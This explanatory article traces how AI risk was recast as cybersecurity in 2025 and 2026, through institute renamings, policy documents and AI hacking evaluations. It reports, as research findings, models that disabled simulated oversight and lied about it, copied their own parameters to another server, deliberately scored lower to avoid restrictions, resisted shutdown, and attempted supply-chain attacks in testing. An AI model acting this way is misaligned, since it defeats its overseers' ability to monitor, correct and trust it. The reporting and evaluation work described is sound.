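# Cybersecurity as the leading framing of AI risk in 2025 and 2026

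## The AI risk debate before 2025 and the terms needed to follow it

AI risk refers to the harms that artificial intelligence may cause, from wrong medical advice to the end of humanity. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, governments and AI companies began to discuss it mainly as a matter of cybersecurity, the protection of computers and networks against intruders. They worried that existing models could help people break into computer systems, and spoke less about what far more powerful AI might do one day. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in spring 2026 the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview caused widespread alarm. From July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to take a series of actions with little human direction) attacked real systems, and people again debated the older fear of losing control of AI.

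Officials may have added hacking to their list of AI risks without taking attention or policy effort away from the others. In *Securing the Frontier*, the security-policy analyst Megan Stifel compares the alarm over Mythos with the alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and finds loss of control among the worries both times.

### What framing means

In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. His example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters singled out civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

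Framing can have a large effect even when the facts stay the same. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same option was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it.

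An AI model that could read and write computer code better than most professionals might be described as a hacking tool. The problem is then that criminals and hostile states will use it against badly defended software, and the remedy is to vet its users, give defenders a head start and repair flaws faster. A trade union might describe the same model as a threat to jobs. Employers are then the cause, and the remedies are retraining, bargaining rights or a tax. Others may point out that a model this good at programming can help to build its own successor, which nobody may be able to correct. In that case, the cause is a race between developers, and the remedy is to slow down or stop.

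All three descriptions could be accurate at once, but they differ in which minister responds and which options are never considered. Entman thought omissions could matter as much as inclusions. He notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, but did not consider negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Similarly, people who have accepted the hacking description may argue about who should have access to the model without asking whether anyone should have built it. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers have adopted it.

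### The argument of 2023 and 2024

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter posed four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation, but none about hacking. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed early on, and the number of signatures later passed 31,000.

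On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks of the same scale, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The statement marked the high point of existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future) as a public theme. In Entman's terms, it is a thin frame because it names a problem but no cause and hardly any remedy. That may help explain why company heads could sign it, whereas the pause letter had blamed the race between their companies and asked them to stop.

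An opposing camp put bias, labour and misinformation first. The pause letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected to the letter, arguing that the harms were already present and came from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that science fiction was being presented as science. In early 2024, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in Scientific American, listed wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft and deepfake pornography.

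These critics also objected to the attention existential risk received. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, wrote that existential worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing problems, though they did not measure the diversion. The complaint that one AI risk displaces another is therefore older than the turn to cybersecurity, but in 2023 the complaint was that existential risk displaced more immediate ones. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them.

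Others rejected the choice between present and future harms. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its press release that governments had to address immediate and future harms together. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) objected that critics such as *Nature* wanted to set aside the question of extinction or push it into the distant future. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, endorsed a working group's view that present harms and uncertain hazards both needed urgent attention.

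Both camps cited cybersecurity as a risk. Kapoor and Narayanan listed security among the real harms, as opposed to the speculative ones. Chatbots were leaking confidential details, and a hijacked assistant might expose its owner's data or spread a worm. None of that required a more capable model. The 28 countries and the European Union that met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 placed cybersecurity among the dangers of the most advanced systems. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) distinguishes intentional misuse from unintended problems of control, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. It also mentions bias and privacy. Governments therefore already treated AI-assisted hacking as a leading concern before 2025.

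### Families of risk

The Bletchley governments also started a regular scientific assessment. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Separating loss of control from ordinary malfunctions makes the politics easier to follow and gives four families of risk.

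- **Misuse** is harm done by people who use an AI system for it on purpose, as in fraud, blackmail or an attack on a hospital's network.
- **Accident** is a failure that nobody intended. In one case that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, the news site CNET drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.
- **Loss of control** means an AI system acting outside what its operators authorised, in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for something graver, a system outside *anyone's* control that people could recover only at extreme cost or not at all. A good deal of later disagreement about whether an incident "was" loss of control comes down to these two definitions.
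- **Social harm** arises from widespread use and need not involve any fault or ill will: lost jobs, discrimination, weakened judgement. Bengio and colleagues treat labour markets and human autonomy under this head, but they left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. They explain that they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement other bodies' work.

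Hacking can fall into more than one family of AI risk. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank, that is misuse. If an agent breaks in because the bank's server was blocking a task its operator had set, the case counts as an accident or loss of control, even though the technical steps may be identical. Much of the debate from 2025 onwards depends on this ambiguity.

"Safety" and "security" are also used inconsistently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. The paper illustrates this with two ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals whether noise on the line has garbled it. But an interceptor can alter the text and compute a new checksum, so guarding against deliberate changes requires a secret key. The paper defines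 AI security as protecting the *AI system*, for instance against thieves who want to steal the model, whereas officials often use the term to mean protecting everybody else from attacks that people carry out with AI.

### How a software flaw becomes a break-in

A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software that somebody can use to break its security. For example, a dental practice lets patients read their bills online, and the web address of each bill ends in a number. The program checks that visitors have logged in but not whether the bill they open is their own, so a patient who changes 4071 to 4072 sees a stranger's bill.

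The patient has done little harm so far, but a thief writes a few lines of code that open the page for each number in turn and save it. This code is an **exploit**, a working method of using the flaw to gain access or control. Some of the pages belong to staff accounts, and one has a link for resetting the manager's password. The thief resets it, locks the practice out of its records and demands money.

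A flaw is a **zero-day** while the software's maker does not know of it, or if the maker has no fix ready when the attack comes. The name means that the maker has had zero days to repair it. The repair, called a **patch**, protects only the practices that install it. It can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one, so the days just after a patch comes out are risky for anyone slow to update.

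An AI model can do parts of this work, by reading the program to find the missing check or by writing the code that exploits it. An **AI agent** can attempt the whole sequence. Who can use a model this way depends partly on how its developer releases it. With an **open-weight model**, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter a copy. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it unmonitored. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

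### Speculative and capability-linked risk

Kapoor and Narayanan contrasted "speculative" harms with "real" ones, and "speculative" has sounded dismissive ever since. The word is more useful as a neutral term. A speculative risk is a harm that people predict from theory or trends but that nobody has yet observed. A capability-linked risk is a harm that would follow from something testers can show a current model doing. The terms classify risks by the kind of evidence for them, which has no bearing on how bad the harm would be and does not by itself settle how likely it is. For example, the case for an atomic explosion rested on theory and small experiments before July 1945, and the theory was right. A model that can guess weak passwords poses a capability-linked risk, but a minor one.

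Risks can also change category. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan classed job automation as a speculative harm. By early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, but no effect on overall employment.

It is hard to say whether a danger that has appeared only in a laboratory is a speculative risk or a capability-linked one. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another experiment from the same study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and parameters to a new server.

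Whether a risk is capability-linked or speculative depends on the specific harm. An agent switching off the monitoring on a company's server is a capability-linked risk, since the experiment shows more or less that act. Permanent loss of control over AI is still speculative. To get there from the experiment, one must assume that models will combine many such abilities, over long periods, against people who are trying to stop them. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that systems could not yet do this because agents lost track of longer tasks and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. But they also found that the relevant abilities were improving. In hacking, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, which makes AI-assisted data theft a capability-linked risk but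 leaves a months-long national blackout speculative.

The two fields nonetheless differ in how much a capability test can show. Bengio and colleagues point out that loss of control requires a *propensity* as well as a capability, meaning that the system must tend to use its abilities against its operators' wishes, in a setting that gives it the opportunity. In misuse, the human attacker supplies the intention, so a capability test covers much more of what the harm requires. Propensity is harder to test, because an instruction such as "at all costs" may itself produce the behaviour under study, and because leading models now often recognise that they are being tested. Even so, a low score on a capability test does not always mean that the model lacks the ability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

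## How "AI safety" became "AI security" in 2025

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The new American name does not include "security", but most of CAISI's new duties concerned it. Officials in both countries used "security" to mean three different things, often without making clear which they meant.

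### What "security" could mean

In the debate about hacking, security usually means protecting people from attacks that others carry out with AI. For example, a gang might have a model write the code to break into a hospital's network.

Specialists more often use "AI security" to mean protecting the AI system itself, as Lin and colleagues do. Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraudulent transfers, and a thief slips doctored records into the training data so that the model learns to let his transfers through. The model is the target, and the thief may not have used any AI. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, from February 2025, experts agreed that "AI security" meant guarding models against threats such as hacking and poisoned data, but disagreed about what "safety" meant.

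National security is broader than either, covering a state's defence against rival powers and the advantages it wants to keep over them. The US government cites national security when it stops Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, even though no hacking is involved and the buyer may want the chips for something harmless. National security can also be a reason to build AI faster, which fits oddly with the purpose of an institute set up to find out whether AI is safe.

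Official texts can move between these meanings within a page. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the section on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, begins with AI as a tool for both attackers and defenders. The next paragraph turns to the danger that intruders will poison or trick the AI systems that infrastructure operators use. Apart from a general hope that operators will adopt AI defences, the remedies (in Entman's sense) mostly address this second problem: guidance on "AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats", a channel for sharing known flaws in AI, and a centre for exchanging "AI-security threat information". A water company worried about criminals using AI would get much help from these measures only if the new centre interpreted its remit broadly.

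### The Paris summit, February 2025

The AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, followed the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. EU governments received the text of its declaration three days before the opening, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The problems the declaration named were unequal access to AI, market concentration, effects on jobs, energy use and risks to "information integrity". It also listed human rights, gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property as matters for global reflection.

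The Paris text left out cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, all of which had concerned the governments at Bletchley. Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and included "safe" and "secure" among the adjectives for the AI they wanted. A footnote limited the text to civil uses of AI, which explains the omission of military systems but not of criminal hacking. If anything displaced cybersecurity and the more speculative risks in this document, it was social harm.

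Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration. A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The second objection fits the text, which hardly covers national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI, nevertheless found it hard to identify exactly what the government disagreed with. In a letter that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation as the spokesperson and noted that Britain had signed other agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity, at the summit.

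The American vice president was more hostile to the idea of safety. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and "hand-wringing about safety" would not. He advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asked for safety regulation, because the rules might protect it from competitors.

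Vance did warn of dangers, mostly to national security and American technology. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He dismissed the fear that AI would replace workers. He also warned of bias, by which he meant ideological slant, and gave the example of image generators that had shown George Washington as black. Critics of AI in 2023 had used the word to mean discrimination, for instance in housing.

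### Britain renames its institute

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed four kinds of risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The government put all four risks under "security", though most people would call fraud and abuse images crimes rather than threats to national security.

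The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but it is not obvious how much work this removed. Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle argued in a written statement to Parliament (repeated in the House of Lords as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". If so, Kyle was mainly changing how the government described the institute, and bias had never been central to its work.

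The government kept loss of control in the institute's stated remit and mentioned it to legislators, but left it out of the press release, the announcement journalists were most likely to read. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, dated 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote that the government must also think about future risks, including those that come "from the models themselves" rather than from people misusing them. He credited the warning to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and added that Britain must not ignore such risks as it deployed AI across its infrastructure. The statement to Parliament contains almost the same passage.

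*UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, an article in the trade publication Computing, reported that the institute would drop bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" to focus on cybersecurity and crime. The institute did not drop the risks of AI, and the article left out chemical and biological weapons, which the government had listed first. The AI Security Institute has since described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which would also have fit its old name.

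### America drops "safety" too

The American change came on 3 June, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced CAISI as a "pro-innovation, pro-science" successor to the safety institute, also within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been used for too long "under the guise of national security", and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. In an opinion piece the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

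CAISI's tasks cover all three meanings of security. It was to write guidelines for securing AI systems, which concerns attacks on AI. It was to evaluate models for abilities that could endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which mostly concerns attacks made with AI. It was also to compare American with foreign systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' models and secure American dominance of international standards, which concerns rivalry between states. The search for backdoors could also fall under attacks on AI, since a backdoor is a hidden way into a system or a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

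A "demonstrable" risk is much the same as a capability-linked one. A tester can demonstrate hacking with a working break-in, but nobody can produce a comparable demonstration of permanent loss of control, so the word favours hacking. The wording does not strictly rule out research on uncontrolled AI, since "such as" leaves the list open and laboratories had already shown models evading oversight in experiments. But the department did not name accidents, bias or loss of control among CAISI's duties, and the list mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' AI systems.

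### The Action Plan, July 2025

The White House published its plan the following month under the names of the president's science adviser, his AI adviser, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. It is the most comprehensive of the 2025 documents and covers a wider range of risks than readers might expect from its reputation as a deregulatory plan.

The section on frontier models lists the risks of cyberattacks, "novel security vulnerabilities", and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to test for these risks with developers. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose" them "in the near future", and that American models would give a preview of what adversaries would soon have. In mid-2025, the White House still presented AI-assisted hacking as partly a future risk.

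The plan proposed firmer measures for biology than for cybersecurity, where it relied on guidance and information sharing. For biology, it proposed that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen both orders and customers, and it called for enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The difference might suggest more concern about engineered diseases than about hacking.

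Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations managing AI risks. Federal agencies were also to buy language models only from developers who kept those models free of "top-down ideological bias". Bias stayed on the agenda, as it had in Vance's speech, but it now meant ideological bias.

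Several risks outside cybersecurity survived:

- On jobs, the plan called for a research hub to study AI's effects on the labour market, and for rapid retraining of people whose jobs AI displaces. This sits awkwardly with Vance's assurance in Paris that AI would never replace human beings.
- It proposed standards to help courts deal with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) that somebody submits as evidence.
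- The plan also proposed a research programme under the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), on AI control and on robustness against attack.

The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in its research programme. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. A researcher worried about human extinction might say the same, but the plan's stated concern is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". Much of the research could serve either purpose, but the military one requires only a system reliable enough to deploy and gives no grounds for stopping if nobody can build one.

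Some people who worked on AI risk were pleased. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) listed the section on testing frontier models first among the promising recommendations, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

### How people reacted to the new names

Most of the public argument was about the British renaming. Birtwistle told LBC that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope, and Axios likewise reported that a narrow approach might leave out ethical harms. For example, a welfare office's model might wrongly flag claimants from one ethnic group as likely fraudsters, causing many to lose their benefits. This would fall outside every meaning of security above, because nobody attacked anyone or tampered with the model, and no foreign power gained. Kyle replied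 in his letter that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through a competition for technical remedies and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that systems work as they should. That meets part of the objection, but he did not say who would test frontier models for bias.

Others worried that a focus on misuse would draw attention away from malfunction. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of Kyle's announcement, pointed out that every harm on the British list had a clear perpetrator, whereas a model that fails while running a power grid or a financial market has none. The Center compared focusing on misuse alone to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether it is safe, and argued that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. Kyle's letter, ten days later, shows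 that Britain was not focused only on misuse, but the objection still has some force because he announced a new team for criminal misuse and none for risks from the models themselves.

Some critics had different complaints. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military and national security uses of frontier AI, which it considered risky in themselves because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) objected that the UK institute still focused on risk at all, and called for an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that the new names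 might make little difference, since everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway".

People mostly implied that a narrower remit would win broader support. The Center for AI Policy observed that, for some people, "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. By that reasoning, an institute that dealt only with weapons and hacking would have fewer opponents. Kyle wrote that the change brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it. In America, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed CAISI in MacKenzie's press release, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He said that the survival of the institute's core mission under a new name reflected bipartisan support, but that Congress still had to give it enough money and authority. Neither he nor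 Kyle cited a poll or a vote. Carson's point was also about continuity, so it is only weak evidence that narrowing the remit won support.

### The change of language came before the strongest evidence

Both governments had adopted the language of security by July 2025. The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview came in spring 2026, more than a year after Kyle spoke in Munich, and the incidents that revived the debate about loss of control began in July 2026, a year after the Action Plan. Those events may have reinforced the security framing, but they cannot have caused governments to adopt it.

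Officials had some evidence in early 2025. Kyle's letter referred to a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, but it gave no figures and did not separate hacking from other capabilities, such as chemistry. Governments had already shared a concern about hacking more than a year earlier, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, where they treated it as a matter of "safety". Better evidence about hacking might explain why officials became more worried about it, but it does not explain why they changed the word.

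Between the Bletchley and Paris summits, Labour took power in Britain in July 2024 and Donald Trump took office in the United States in January 2025. Kyle's department hoped that a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence in AI, so that more businesses would use it and the economy would grow. Vance and Lutnick wanted fewer rules, an end to what they called censorship, and a lasting American lead over China. The new governments' stated reasons for their approach had little to do with how well a model could break into a computer.

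## How well AI models hack in controlled tests

No model could yet complete an expert-level hacking exercise in AISI's tests in February 2025, when Kyle wrote of a "clear upward trend" in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts to break into a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building and securing, and all 12 succeeded.

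Most of the evidence from the months between comes from three kinds of test. Each capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill. Exploit benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Cyber ranges simulate a whole network, which the model must take over step by step.

### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a string of characters, called the flag, in a small system with a deliberate weakness. The model passes if it retrieves the flag. An exercise based on the dental practice described earlier might consist of only the billing page, with the flag printed on another patient's bill.

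AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the test exercises by the experience a person would typically need to complete them. The easiest level, "technical non-expert", requires a technical background but little knowledge of security. "Apprentice" exercises correspond to one to three years in the field, "practitioner" to three to ten, and "expert" to more than ten.

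According to AISI, models could complete apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had a 73 percent success rate on expert-level exercises. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the model scored about 95 and 85 percent on the two easiest levels, where several rival models did about as well. By then, only the harder exercises could separate the leading models, and AISI had few of them. Of the 70 exercises it uses for comparisons over time, eight are at expert level.

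Passing a test shows that a model has a particular skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. It does not show that the model could use what it learned on one machine to reach the next, as most serious attacks require. The test is also guaranteed to contain a weakness, while a real intruder can't be sure there is one.

AISI uses the same exercises to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that AISI's estimate of the time it takes this length to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. That raised the estimated yearly growth from almost threefold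 to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

AISI's exercises are too easy to show the limit of Mythos Preview's ability. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes). Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can complete, measured by the time an expert would need.

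The trend before Mythos is better supported, though AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Leaving out any single model changes the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from separate data on general programming tasks, collected by the research non-profit METR.

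### Exploit benchmarks

An exploit benchmark gives the model a known flaw. If the target were the dental practice's software, the model might receive the faulty program, the patch and a short description of the missing check. It would then have to write code that uses the flaw to retrieve the bills.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and related browsers. Lee and Brumley objected that earlier benchmarks had counted a crash as a success. A crash proves that the flaw is real, but an attacker still has to control what the program does next. They therefore defined 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code, through crashing the program and reading or altering its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks every milestone, so a model cannot pass by claiming success. The software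 records which lines of code ran, confirms a crash by running the same input on the flawed and repaired versions, and tests control over memory with random values that change every time, so memorised answers are useless.

In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested nearly always reached the flawed code and often caused a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran code of its own, on one flaw and using OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) counted 21 by including runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep working or to wrap up. They work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude trials itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts.

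The benchmark was hard at first, but Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it later in 2026.

A high score is impressive, since Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who builds a working exploit for each of these flaws. But it does not show that the model could have found the flaws itself, and full control of V8 gives an attacker control of one browser tab, not the whole computer. Patched browsers are safe from these exploits, so the benchmark is most relevant to the risky days just after a patch comes out.

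Results can depend a good deal on what the testers count. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, covers 898 repaired flaws and gives the model two hours on each. In the basic version, with some defences switched off, Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 tasks, 157 of them through the intended flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in February 2026, captured 36, 15 of them through the intended flaw, so Mythos was far ahead on both counts. Counting only the intended flaw is the better measure of skill with an assigned flaw, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

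These benchmarks also supply source code, which may inflate the scores of models that are good at reading it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes tests of Mythos Preview by the security company XBOW, which found it exceptionally strong at analysing code. But the model's results fell more when it lost access to the running system than when it lost the source code. Many weaknesses come from how people configure and connect programs, so reading one program's code would not reveal them. XBOW also found the model weaker on tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run.

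### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out the steps of an attack in sequence. For the dental practice, the range would include the reception computers, staff accounts and patient records, and the model would have to get from the reception computers to the patient records without help.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers record how many attempts reach the end and how far the others get. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside.

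Models were improving on such simulations before Mythos. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. In a simulated attack on a company, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. Performance fell sharply when a model had to manage several processes at once or do work for which there was little training data, such as reverse engineering.

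The next month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office-type systems on the way to those computers, so the test gave little evidence of whether it could attack the machinery.

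In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

### What ten attempts can prove

With only ten attempts, a rise from 3 successes to 6 within weeks is weak evidence that ability doubled. A model makes different choices each time, so luck can move the count far from the model's true success rate.

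Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true success rate of 7 percent would succeed 3 or more times in about 2.5 percent of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would succeed 3 or fewer times in about 2.5 percent of them. For 6 successes, the interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent.

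Both versions of Mythos Preview could therefore have had the same true rate, such as 45 percent. The overlap between their intervals does not settle the matter, since intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is statistically clear, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the two versions were equally good, and 9 of the 20 attempts were going to succeed whichever version made them, the newer version would get 6 or more of those 9 successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent before they call a difference real, so this comparison alone does not prove that the newer version was better.

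The wider series of results is much stronger evidence that models in general improved. No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. By July, four publicly released closed models (whose developers keep the parameters private) had finished it, and the two best did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps completed is more informative than the count of completions because it includes failed attempts. It rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the strongest American models tested by July. Luck in individual models' results would not easily produce that pattern.

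However, the intervals cover only chance variation between attempts on the same network, so more attempts would not solve every problem. A model could complete The Last Ones in all of a thousand attempts and still fail on a network with a different layout, and until late 2026 AISI had published results for only a few ranges.

### Kimi K3 and the lag of open-weight models

The earlier models that completed The Last Ones were all closed, so their developers could monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average (CAISI, 2026).

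| Model | Results published | Full completions of The Last Ones | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

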